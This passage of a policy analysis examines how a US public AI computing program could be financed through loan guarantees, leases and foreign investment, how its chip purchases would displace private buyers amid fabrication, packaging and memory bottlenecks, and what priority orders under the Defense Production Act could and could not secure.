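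Suppose an agency guarantees $100 billion of borrowing by data center builders. It expects borrowers to default on 12.5% of the debt and expects to recover 60% of the defaulted amount. Leaving out fees and the timing of payments, the cost is:

$100 billion × 0.125 × (1 − 0.6) = $5 billion

The subsidy cost is 5%, so the agency needs $5 billion from Congress before it can sign, rather than the full $100 billion. If losses turn out higher, the act lets the agency draw the difference from the Treasury without another vote. If one company did all the borrowing and defaulted on the entire debt, taxpayers would lose $40 billion at the same recovery rate.

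The result also depends on the interest rate used to value future payments. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimating the Value of Subsidies for Federal Loans and Loan Guarantees* explains that the act requires the rate on Treasury securities. Private lenders would charge a higher rate for taking the same risk, so the office also publishes "fair-value" estimates that include a market price for risk. For example, if the government lends $100 billion and expects $115.6 billion back after five years, that repayment is worth $95 billion today at a 4% Treasury rate, so the loan costs $5 billion. At a 6% market rate, the repayment is worth $86.4 billion and the loan costs $13.6 billion.

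At the end of fiscal 2024, the government had $1.8 trillion of direct loans outstanding and had guaranteed another $2.2 trillion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Credit Programs*. Most of this credit supports borrowers such as homeowners and students, whose defaults are much easier to predict than an AI company's.

### The two loan offices

The Energy Department's loan office, now called the Office of Energy Dominance Financing, could probably finance all the electricity a state program would need. It had more than $250 billion of lending authority available in July 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Dominance Financing Office Celebrates One Year* (2026). At the McKinsey figure of $2.2 billion to $3.2 billion per gigawatt for generation and transmission, that would pay for roughly 80 to 110 GW. But the authority covers energy-related investments,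 so it probably can't be used to buy chips.

The office has already lent to utilities that serve data centers. In February 2026 it closed a $26.5 billion package for Georgia Power and Alabama Power, which the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Largest Loan in Department History* (2026) calls a record. The money will support hundreds of projects over eight years, including some for hyperscalers' data centers, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOE gives $26.5 billion loan, largest ever, for energy projects*. Power Magazine's *World’s Largest Energy Lender Steers Federal Financing Toward Baseload, Transmission, and Nuclear* reports that in July the office lent up to $3.26 billion to AEP Texas for about 100 transmission projects. The utilities repay these loans from their customers' bills, and taxpayers lose money only if a utility defaults.

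The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital lends to companies in industries that matter to national security. Its director, David Lorch, said in Defense Daily's *Pentagon Office Of Strategic Capital Expanding* that its authority had grown from $984 million to over $210 billion. But Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Investment Office Would Expand Reach With Funding Boost* (2026) reports that the office had provided only $1.25 billion in direct and conditional financing by May 2026.

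A lending limit is of little use without money for the subsidy cost. The Pentagon's budget request, the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026), reports that the office received about $1.45 billion for this in fiscal 2026. At a 5% subsidy rate, that would support $29 billion of loans, less than the price of a one-gigawatt data center. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $20.2 billion, which would support about $200 billion of loans at a 10% rate. All but $216 million of the request is mandatory money, which comes outside the annual spending bills. Republicans could pass that part through reconciliation without Democratic votes, but only until January.

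Lorch's office mainly wants to make loans of $1 billion to $5 billion each. A one-gigawatt data center would need eight loans even if each were $5 billion.

### Shares and tax write-offs

In August 2025 the US government bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It didn't need a new appropriation because it used chip subsidies and related money that Congress had already approved. Taxpayers will gain or lose depending on Intel's share price. Unlike a loan, a new share purchase on that scale would normally need an appropriation for the full amount.

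Companies could also give the government shares. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that President Trump was open to public stakes in AI companies in June 2026. A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested 5% stakes from all the leading developers. A 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion on paper. To get money it could spend, the government would have to sell shares or collect dividends, and a small stake would not let it use the company's chips.

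Under a permanent provision of the 2025 tax law, any profitable company that builds a data center in the United States can deduct the full price of new equipment in the first year. For the $24 billion of servers and networking in a one-gigawatt site, this cuts the owner's first-year tax by $5.0 billion at the 21% corporate rate, compared with $1.0 billion under the ordinary schedule. The owner would have taken the remaining deductions over the next five years anyway. At 5% interest, taking them early is worth about $0.4 billion, or less than 2% of the equipment's price.

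A government laboratory pays no income tax, so it gains nothing from deducting the cost of equipment it owns. If it leases from a private owner, the owner cannot immediately deduct the cost of most equipment leased to governments, but there is an exception for computers on leases of five years or less.

### Japan's $550 billion

In 2025 Japan pledged to invest $550 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. Japan's chief negotiator, Ryosei Akazawa, said the money would consist of loans and guarantees backed by the Japanese government, according to *Have the Japanese turned investment lemons into investment project lemonade?* (2025). At $38 billion per gigawatt, the full amount would pay for about 14 GW of data centers.

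Under the U.S.-Japan trade deal, the US government selects projects and Japan then has 45 days to provide the money, according to CSIS's *New Documents Reveal Next Steps for U.S.-Japan Trade Deal*. The two governments split the cash from each project equally until it reaches an agreed amount, after which the United States gets 90%. Japan may refuse to fund a project, but the memorandum published by Japan's Cabinet Secretariat lets the US president raise tariffs if it does. Congress has no yearly vote on the loans because they come from Japan.

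The largest AI-related commitment so far is $33.3 billion for 9.2 GW of gas plants in Ohio. Akazawa, now trade minister, expects AI and chips to feature heavily in the next round of projects (Stan, 2026, *Japan says progress made on $550B pact*).

Japan's lenders are moving much more slowly than 45 days would suggest. The state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation plans about ¥10 trillion of financing for US investments in its next fiscal year, or $67 billion at 150 yen to the dollar. *対米投資のJBIC事業規模10兆円、財務省が圧縮を論点に 融資承諾は見込み総額の約8.4％* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the finance ministry has questioned whether the bank needs that much, and that the bank's approved loans came to only about 8.4% of the expected total. The lenders also expect repayment, so they have little reason to fund research that earns nothing.

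### Borrowing against a tenant's promise

A builder can borrow more cheaply if a reliable tenant has promised to pay rent for many years. Lenders look mainly at the tenant's credit, and the tenant doesn't have to raise the construction money itself.

OpenAI is using this arrangement at the Ohio site, a former uranium enrichment plant called PORTS-Pike. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build and own a campus with 8 GW of computing capacity, and OpenAI will lease it. The Department of Energy (2026) is contributing land by leasing part of the site to an affiliate of SB Energy, which has agreed to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission lines and speed up the site's cleanup.

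According to Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, AI laboratories are growing faster than their long-term credit can support. OpenAI's promise to pay rent wasn't enough by itself, so Nvidia agreed to cover part of the lease and power payments for 20 years if OpenAI fails to pay. The guarantee applies to the first 4.25 GW and takes effect as buildings open between 2028 and 2030. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia capped it at $105 billion after considering about $250 billion.

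The guarantee covers the land, power and buildings, not the chips. Nvidia expects $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue from each generation of its equipment at the site. Filling the first 4.25 GW with equipment once would therefore cost more than the maximum Nvidia could owe under the guarantee over 20 years.

The Ohio site is also a risky model to copy. Analysts interviewed for *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (Gearino, 2026) saw more potential problems than promise in the gas plant.

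A promise to buy a product, including one made under Title III of the Defense Production Act, can support borrowing in the same way. In July 2025 the Pentagon guaranteed the rare-earth company MP Materials a minimum price for ten years and promised to buy all the magnets from a new plant or find other buyers for them. Two banks committed $1 billion toward building the plant. Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island, and the Energy Department later lent $1 billion for the restart.

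### The dispute over a federal backstop

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told The Wall Street Journal that a federal guarantee could lower the cost of financing AI infrastructure and let the company borrow more. The interviewer asked whether she meant a "federal backstop for chip investment". She answered "Exactly", according to Common Dreams, but withdrew the suggestion within hours.

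Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI had also asked the federal government to extend manufacturing tax incentives to AI data centers. Administration officials then said they were not considering a backstop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

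Through Nvidia's guarantee, a private company has since given OpenAI some of what Friar wanted. Political opposition to federal support has also grown. In October 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters and 11 other Democrats introduced a House resolution against rescuing companies if an AI bubble bursts, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026). Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026) reports that in November Senator Adam Schiff was planning a similar resolution.

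Casar's (2026) House resolution, *Expressing the sense of the House of Representatives*, would not be binding. It opposes help for companies facing insolvency, so it would leave room for a new public program that used guarantees. But supporters would have to explain to a Democratic Congress why a guarantee for AI data centers was different from a bailout.

### Can a program without revenue borrow?

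The main objection to using credit is that a research laboratory that sells nothing can repay a loan only with money from Congress, whereas a utility can use revenue from its customers. If the budget office expected almost no repayment, the subsidy cost would approach 100% of the loan, and a $100 billion loan would need nearly $100 billion up front. The laboratory could raise revenue by selling access to its models, but it would then need more chips to serve customers and would compete with the companies it might depend on for computing capacity.

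A government program could avoid borrowing by leasing data centers that private companies own. The companies would borrow against the government's rent and could find other tenants if the program ended. Leasing works best with standard equipment in places where AI companies also want capacity. The government would still have to pay rent of $33 billion to $39 billion a year for a leading laboratory's research and training capacity.

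Federal budget rules limit how much of that rent an agency can leave for later years. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) treats a long lease as a purchase unless it qualifies as an ordinary operating lease. To qualify, the lease must not run for more than 75% of the asset's useful life or transfer ownership to the government. The asset must also be useful to private customers and not built to the government's unique specifications.

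The 75% rule seriously limits chip leases. An operating lease could run at most three years if the chips last four, or four and a half years if they last six. Data center buildings last much longer, so a 20-year lease on one could qualify. A hardened site for classified work might still not qualify because few private tenants would want it, and putting it on federal land would also count against it.

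Suppose an agency signs a five-year lease at $33 billion a year and OMB treats it as a purchase. At 4% interest, the agency would need about $150 billion from Congress at the start. If the lease instead qualified as an operating lease and the agency could cancel it, the agency would need only the first year's $33 billion plus the cancellation charge. If the agency couldn't cancel, it would generally need money for all five years.

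Lenders would want a high cancellation charge because Congress might stop paying the rent. But the agency has to set aside money for the charge when it signs the contract, so a contract that is safer for lenders requires more money from Congress up front. If the charge were low, the owner would probably ask for higher rent to cover the risk of losing its tenant.

Leasing can also cost more than buying. In 2003 the Congressional Budget Office concluded that an Air Force plan to lease 100 Boeing tanker aircraft was effectively a purchase and would cost more than buying the planes outright. Congress blocked the lease the following year.

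At Epoch AI's prices, the buildings and power equipment for 2.5 to 3 GW of research and training capacity would cost $35 billion to $42 billion. Private lenders could finance much of that over 20 years. Servers and networking would cost another $60 billion to $72 billion, which the government would have to pay within a few years whether it bought or rented the equipment.

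## Would a state program add computing power or take it from companies?

In its first year or two, a state program would take most of its computing power from companies, because chip factories are already full and new ones take years to build. Over five years, it could add more computing power if its orders led manufacturers to expand more than they otherwise would have. Combining existing chips could make one training run larger, but it would not increase total computing power.

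### From design to rack

An AI chip goes through five stages, and a shortage at any of them delays the finished product. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design chips but leave most of the manufacturing to TSMC, a Taiwanese company. TSMC makes the processors on silicon wafers, using its 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer processes for the newest ones. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC then joins the processors to stacks of this memory in a step called advanced packaging, mainly using its CoWoS technology. Finally, data center owners install the chips in racks of servers.

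| Stage | Capacity in late 2026 | Time needed to add more |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Existing designs are available to any buyer | More than five years for a new process and the chips that use it |
| Fabrication | Demand exceeds supply; 2-nanometer capacity should more than double in 2027 | About two years to upgrade a factory, three to five to build one and reach full output |
| Packaging | Over 130,000 wafers a month by year-end; at least 200,000 planned for 2027 | Seven to nine months for the tools alone |
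| Memory | Samsung's 2027 HBM is sold out; SK hynix has requests for over twice its supply | Years; SK hynix expects shortages through 2030 |
| Installation | Limited mainly by finished sites | Weeks to three months, or one to three years if the site doesn't exist |

Fabrication takes the longest to expand. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. Epoch AI estimates that upgrading an existing factory takes about two years, because the equipment alone takes 12 to 18 months to arrive.

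*台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that TSMC is building nearly 20 factories. New 3-nanometer plants should start production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027 and in Japan in 2028. Liu reports in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that in October 2026 the company announced another plant in Taiwan, due in the first half of 2028. That is less than two years after the announcement, perhaps because TSMC already has a cluster of factories in the same science park.

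Even so, TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026). The company's total capacity has historically grown by only about 5% to 9% a year. AI computing power has grown much faster because newer chips provide more computing power per wafer and AI has taken a larger share of the wafers.

Packaging is easier to expand. TSMC's monthly capacity for CoWoS packaging rose from a little over 30,000 wafers in 2024 to 70,000 in 2025, according to 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). TSMC had planned 110,000 for the end of 2026 but is on course for more than 130,000, nearly a fifth more. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports a target of at least 200,000 for 2027. These figures are supply-chain estimates that TSMC has not published.

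Demand has grown even faster. Wei told analysts in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging supply was so tight it was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed competing packaging technology because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. Tom's Hardware reports in *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* that TSMC may raise CoWoS prices by up to 20%, but the company has not confirmed this.

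Memory could become the main bottleneck in AI chip production in 2027. SK hynix expects the combined market for ordinary working memory and HBM to grow by about 25% that year (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*), while CoWoS capacity should grow by at least half. Manufacturers can shift production toward HBM, but each new HBM generation is harder to make and uses more of a factory's resources. Some customers are already switching from 12-layer memory stacks to eight-layer ones so they can build more AI chips from the same amount of memory.

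Chips can be installed quickly if a building with power is ready, but otherwise they can't be installed until it is. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to get delivered hardware working in May 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year.

### How much is already sold

Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four and a half times its planned capital spending for 2026, and $152 billion in other obligations and leases that had not yet begun. Fitzgerald's excerpt from Alphabet's earnings call shows that the purchase commitments cover energy and other items as well as chips. Alphabet did not give a separate figure for chips.

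Adding up different companies' commitments would overstate how much hardware they have reserved, because the same chip can be counted twice. For example, Anthropic's roughly $895 billion of commitments include computing that it will rent from Google, and Google will buy some chips to meet that contract.

The memory makers' contracts show more clearly what a new buyer would face. Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that SK hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers, covering more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. The agreements are usually for five years and backed by deposits. 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* that Samsung has signed long-term contracts with ten large customers, is negotiating with ten more, and wants such contracts to cover 60% to 70% of its 2030 capacity.

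SK hynix says its memory is effectively sold out through 2029, but that includes orders still under negotiation. A government that acted soon could compete for some of the later supply. HBM for 2027 would be much harder to get, because both companies have finished negotiating that year's sales.

Allocations at TSMC can change too. Nvidia and Apple hold most of its scarce capacity, but Amazon's chip unit recently obtained more 3-nanometer production, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). TSMC denies favoring particular customers, but it checks whether their data centers are progressing so that its chips don't sit in storage. A state program with money but no site might therefore struggle to get a large allocation.

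### How to calculate displacement

When a government buys chips in a tight market, the price rises, so manufacturers make more and private buyers buy fewer. Displacement is the part of the government's purchase that private buyers would otherwise have bought.

Let *s* be the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1%, and *d* the percentage by which private purchases fall. If the government buys a small share *g* of the market, the extra supply and the lost private purchases must together equal *g*:

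*s* × price rise + *d* × price rise = *g*

The price therefore rises by *g*/(*s* + *d*). New supply meets a share *s*/(*s* + *d*) of the government's purchase, and the remaining *d*/(*s* + *d*) is computing power that other buyers give up.

Nobody has good estimates of these elasticities for AI chips, so the table uses illustrative values. A useful starting point is *d* = 1, which describes companies that spend a fixed budget whatever chips cost. The last column assumes the government buys 10% of the market.

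| Horizon | *s* | *d* | Met by new supply | Displaced | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year, fixed private budgets | 0.1 | 1 | 9% | 91% | 9% |
| One year, companies determined to buy | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Five years, fixed private budgets | 2 | 1 | 67% | 33% | 3% |
| Five years, companies more sensitive to price | 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 2.5% |

A state program would need $60 billion to $72 billion of hardware, or about 10% of the annual AI hardware market, to match a leading laboratory's research and training capacity within a year. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. If servers and networking take the same share of that spending as they do in a one-gigawatt data center, the hardware market is about $630 billion a year.

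With *d* = 1, a 3 GW program would take about 2.7 GW from private buyers on the one-year horizon and 1 GW on the five-year horizon. If companies were determined to buy at almost any price, they would give up less, but everyone would pay much more. Companies may also become more sensitive to price over five years, as they have time to change their designs or plans. The amount taken from them would then fall more slowly than the growth in supply suggests.

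The formula is less accurate for large purchases. Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized program would spend about $195 billion a year on hardware, nearly a third of today's $630 billion market. If supply were fixed and private buyers kept spending $630 billion, prices would rise by 31%. The government would get 24% of the year's hardware, all of which would otherwise have gone to other buyers. It would get about a quarter fewer chips than it could have bought at the original price.

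The formula also assumes that prices rise until supply matches demand, which isn't happening at TSMC. Wei said the company's customers could not survive a sudden four- or fivefold price increase, so it would not impose one. When a manufacturer keeps prices down and rations its output, each chip it allocates to the government is one that another customer doesn't get, so displacement in the short run is close to 100%, whatever the value of *d*.

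### Which buyers would lose out?

A state program could also take supply from companies other than AI laboratories. TSMC's factories make smartphone processors too, and 21% of its revenue in the third quarter came from smartphones. If wafers are the bottleneck, the program could take some of its supply from phone makers. If packaging or HBM is the bottleneck, it would have to take most of its supply from other buyers of AI chips, because phones use little of either.

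AI chips outside the leading laboratories run advertising and recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and many other services. If a government bought chips for its own program, OpenAI and Anthropic might outbid those users for the remaining ones, so the purchase could slow smaller companies much more than the leaders the government was trying to catch.

### Does public research crowd out private research?

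Economists have studied a similar question, whether public research and development (R&D) causes companies to do less R&D of their own ("crowding out") or more ("crowding in").

Austan Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) compared federal R&D spending with the pay of American scientists and engineers, using census survey data from 1968 to 1994. Pay rose when federal spending rose, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who often work on defense projects. Most R&D money goes to salaries, and training more scientists takes years, so part of each extra dollar paid for higher salaries instead of more research. Goolsbee calculated that studies ignoring this could overstate the effect of R&D funding by 30% to 50%. Companies without government contracts also had to pay researchers more, which would lead them to do less research.

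In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen found that a 10% rise in government-funded R&D led to a 4.3% rise in privately funded R&D, or 5% to 6% in a later version of the paper. Most of the increase came from hiring more researchers, and only a small part came from higher pay. They used data on industries in the mostly rich countries of the OECD and on individual French firms. Because governments may choose to fund industries that are already growing, they looked at changes in national defense R&D budgets, which depend heavily on military and political events, and predicted how much of each change would reach each industry.

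Both results can be right. An industry that receives public money may hire researchers from other industries, and a study of that industry's own spending would not measure the loss to the others. Public money can also help companies pay for equipment and produce knowledge that makes further private research worthwhile.

Goolsbee's result is probably the better guide to the first few years of a state AI program. Few people have run frontier training, so a new laboratory would have to hire many of them from companies. Chips present the same problem on a larger scale, since a laboratory spends far more on compute than on staff. Companies are more likely to increase their own research spending if the program pays them for research and shares what it learns, but they would still need chips.

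### Could guaranteed demand get more factories built?

Supporters of a state buyer can argue that chipmakers build too little because they fear a slump in demand. TSMC does discount its customers' forecasts. Wei joked that he believed each customer's forecast but not the total. A binding government order with a deposit should carry more weight than a forecast.

SK hynix is also keeping the option to slow its expansion. It is bringing forward construction of its factory buildings but will open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment as demand requires, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026). A long government contract could persuade the company to install that equipment sooner.

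At the moment, though, a lack of demand isn't limiting most expansion. TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion without a state AI program, and it roughly doubled its forecast of equipment purchases between the end of 2025 and July 2026, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026). The company describes equipment supply as tight. Another guaranteed customer might simply replace a private one that would have financed the same factory.

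A guarantee would do more if private demand weakened. Chip stocks fell in Asia in October 2026 amid doubts about whether AI companies could keep paying for expansion. If those companies canceled orders, a state program could buy chips from factories that would otherwise stand partly idle, taking very little computing power from companies. It could also keep half-finished factories on schedule. The government would have to commit to several years of purchases, which is difficult if Congress can cut off the money each year.

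A state buyer would do little except raise prices for chips needed in 2027. Orders placed now for delivery in 2030 or 2031 are more likely to increase supply, because manufacturers have time to expand production. Compulsory priority would put the government ahead of other buyers, but it would not shorten the time needed to build a factory.

### Pooling the chips that already exist

A government could also bring several companies' chips under one organization. Berg and Ho's estimate of a training run four to five times larger is based on this kind of concentration. All of the computing power would be taken from other uses, but a company could get its chips back after a 100-day run.

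Pooling chips works best if the goal is one very large run and the chips are similar and well connected. Those conditions are hard to meet because the leading laboratories use a mix of Nvidia, Google and Amazon hardware at many sites, and software written for one kind of chip often needs work before it runs well on another. The laboratories could also get part of the gain without a state program by giving a larger share of their chips to a single run.

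## Can the Defense Production Act put the government first in line?

The Defense Production Act can put the government first in line at a US supplier, often within weeks. It has no legal force over a factory in Taiwan or South Korea, where most AI chips and their memory come from. A government program could use it to get chips that Nvidia had promised to other customers, but could not use it to make TSMC produce more. The Act will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again.

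Congress passed the Act in September 1950, during the Korean War. Title I lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them first. Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production.

### How a rated order works

A rated order is a normal purchase order with a priority rating, a required delivery date and a signed statement that the supplier must comply. A DO order goes ahead of unrated orders, and a DX order goes ahead of both. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, nearly all of them DO. It keeps DX for a short list of programs, such as nuclear missiles, because a top rating helps less when many buyers have one.

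A supplier generally has to accept a rated order for anything it normally sells, and it can't charge more than it would an unrated customer. The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocations Program* (2026) requires the supplier to meet the order's terms even if that disrupts unrated orders it accepted earlier. New Interior Department rules give a supplier 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order, 10 for a DX order and two for some emergency orders, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026).

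There are a few exceptions. A supplier that can't meet the delivery date must say so and offer the earliest date it can meet. A supplier may also refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use, which could protect a cloud company that designs chips only for its own data centers.

The rating also passes down the supply chain. If a server maker needs chips to fill a DX order, it must put the DX rating on its chip order, and the chip company must do the same with its own suppliers. Willfully ignoring a rating is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large company, but the government can also ask a court to order compliance.

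Title I also allows allocation orders, which control how companies distribute goods or use their capacity. The government could, for example, make Nvidia set aside a tenth of its shipments for rated orders. Allocation orders are rare, but the Federal Emergency Management Agency used one in April 2020 to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country.

Before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The president must also find that the government can't meet its defense needs any other way without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A normal rated order doesn't need these findings. But if the government put DX ratings on orders for a third of the AI chips made in a year, other customers could reasonably argue in court that it was controlling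 the civilian market without making the required findings.

### An order for 100,000 AI chips

Suppose a state program orders 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips. They would cost about €3.25 billion at the price in the European budget and would provide about as much computing power as 250,000 H100s.

1. The program needs authority to rate the order. The Commerce Department runs the system for industrial goods and lets the Pentagon rate orders for approved defense programs. The Act's definition of national defense includes military, energy and space programs, so a laboratory run by the Pentagon would qualify more easily than one run by a civilian science agency.
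2. The program sends a DX order to an American server maker, which puts the same rating on its order to Nvidia.
3. Nvidia has 10 working days to respond. It can't refuse because it has already promised the chips to Microsoft or Meta.
4. Nvidia diverts chips that it has in stock or expects from its suppliers. On Epoch AI's estimates, the world is adding about 24 million H100-equivalents this year, so the order takes about four days of world output, or perhaps a week of Nvidia's.
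5. Nvidia passes the rating to TSMC in Taiwan, where it has no legal force. TSMC can treat the order like any other.

The government would probably get its chips, because Nvidia is a US company and decides which customers receive them. Other customers would wait up to a week longer. But a priority rating under the Act wouldn't make TSMC shift wafers from Apple to Nvidia, or make SK hynix send Nvidia more memory.

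TSMC has to give rated orders priority at its Arizona factories because they are on US soil. This would help only partly, since most of the packaging and memory would still come from abroad.

A larger order would cause much longer delays. Matching a leading laboratory's research and training capacity would require about 10% of a year's AI hardware. If the government took that much over a year, private buyers would finish the year about five weeks behind. On Epoch AI's cost figures, a finished one-gigawatt data center without chips costs its owner about $1.8 billion a year. A five-week wait would therefore cost the owner about $175 million, plus any lost revenue, and this cost would not appear in the federal budget.

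### What allied suppliers could add

The Pentagon has "security of supply" arrangements with more than a dozen countries, which by 2024 included South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Each government agrees to help the other get priority for its orders from local companies, and companies can sign a code of conduct pledging to try to provide it. These arrangements could help the United States get South Korean memory or Dutch chipmaking machines, but they are not binding, so a company that has already sold its output under five-year contracts could decline. Taiwan had no such arrangement in 2024, so the United States would have to negotiate with TSMC or the Taiwanese government.

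The Act also lets companies make voluntary agreements to coordinate production plans under government supervision, with a defense against antitrust suits. Chip designers, server makers and memory companies could use such an agreement to decide together whose orders to delay. President Trump found in June 2026 that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The president must make that finding before consulting industry on these agreements. Trump's finding concerned munitions, but a president could make a similar one for chips.

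### An order for large transformers

The Act works better for transformers, at least those made in the United States. Hyosung's Memphis factory, which makes large ones, must prioritize rated orders even though the company is South Korean.

If the program needs large transformers for a data center, its agency can rate the order under the same Commerce Department system that covers chips. The Department of Energy's *Energy Priorities and Allocations System* covers energy itself, such as gas or electricity, but not equipment such as transformers.

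The government can also use section 101(c) if a private company is building the power supply. This section lets it prioritize private orders for equipment that would expand the domestic energy supply. The government must first find that the equipment is scarce, critical and essential to that goal, following procedures in the Department of Energy's *Materials Allocation and Priority Performance Under Contracts or Orders* (1978). A utility or data center developer could therefore benefit from a priority rating on transformers without selling them to the government.

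Once the factory accepts the order, it moves the 20 units ahead of transformers for its other customers. It also passes the rating to US suppliers of copper, steel and other parts. Cleveland-Cliffs, the only US maker of the special steel in transformer cores, would have to fill the factory's order first. Foreign suppliers would not have to give the order priority.

A rating can save a lot of time here because a buyer spends much of the wait in a queue, but it can't shorten the months it takes to build the transformer. The other customers in the queue are mostly utilities, and one of them might need its transformer to connect the same data center to the grid. An agency would have to check for this before placing the order.

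The main limit is that the United States imports most of its large transformers. Putting a priority rating on an order at a US factory does not increase the factory's capacity.

### Title III and the money behind it

Title III allows loans, loan guarantees, purchases, subsidies and purchase commitments, which could, for example, persuade a transformer manufacturer to add a production line. The recipient must be a US, Canadian, British or Australian business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), so Title III can't directly pay for a chip factory in Taiwan.

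Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). About three-quarters of that came from a 2021 pandemic law.

| Law | Money for the Act |
|---|---|
| American Rescue Plan Act, 2021 | $10 billion |
| CARES Act, 2020 | $1 billion |
| Reconciliation law, 2025 | $1 billion |
| Ukraine supplemental, 2022 | $600 million |
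| Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | $500 million |

The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027, including $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. Even if Congress provided the full amount and the Pentagon spent it only on AI, the money would pay for about 0.8 GW of data center capacity.

Congress probably won't provide the requested money. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump’s DPA Play*, $30 billion of the request depends on a reconciliation bill. Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said in November that Congress was "out of time" for one (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). Without that bill, about $0.4 billion of the request would remain.

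Other limits make Title III a poor way to fund a large program. The fund that pays for it can carry over only $750 million of uncommitted money each year, about 2% of the cost of a one-gigawatt data center. Purchases, commitments and subsidies that total more than $50 million for one shortage normally need an act of Congress. The president can waive that requirement in an emergency, but the waiver doesn't provide any money.

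### How the government used the Act for energy in 2026

The government has spent much of 2026 expanding the Act's use for energy, which could help a public AGI program get electricity. In March, the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) transferred the section 101(c) powers from the commerce secretary to the energy secretary.

On April 20, President Trump issued five determinations, the formal findings the government needs before it can use much of Title III. They covered grid equipment, large energy projects, natural gas, coal and baseload power, and petroleum. The grid determination, the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), found that US industry could not supply transformers and similar equipment in time without help. It also waived the usual requirements, including the $50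 million limit.

A determination doesn't provide any money. When ENR published *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks* that month, the Energy Department had not named any projects or funding. Congress had separately given the department $375 million for the transformer supply chain, but FAS thought the department could use that money only for supporting work such as planning and analysis.

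By October, the administration was spending the Act's money on fossil fuels. It funded a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, one of several Republican-backed projects described in *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (Roll Call, 2026). *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the administration also planned to fund oil refining to lower fuel prices, though experts doubted this would work. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general way to subsidize favored industries, and these uses support that argument. An AI program would have to compete with those industries for the money.

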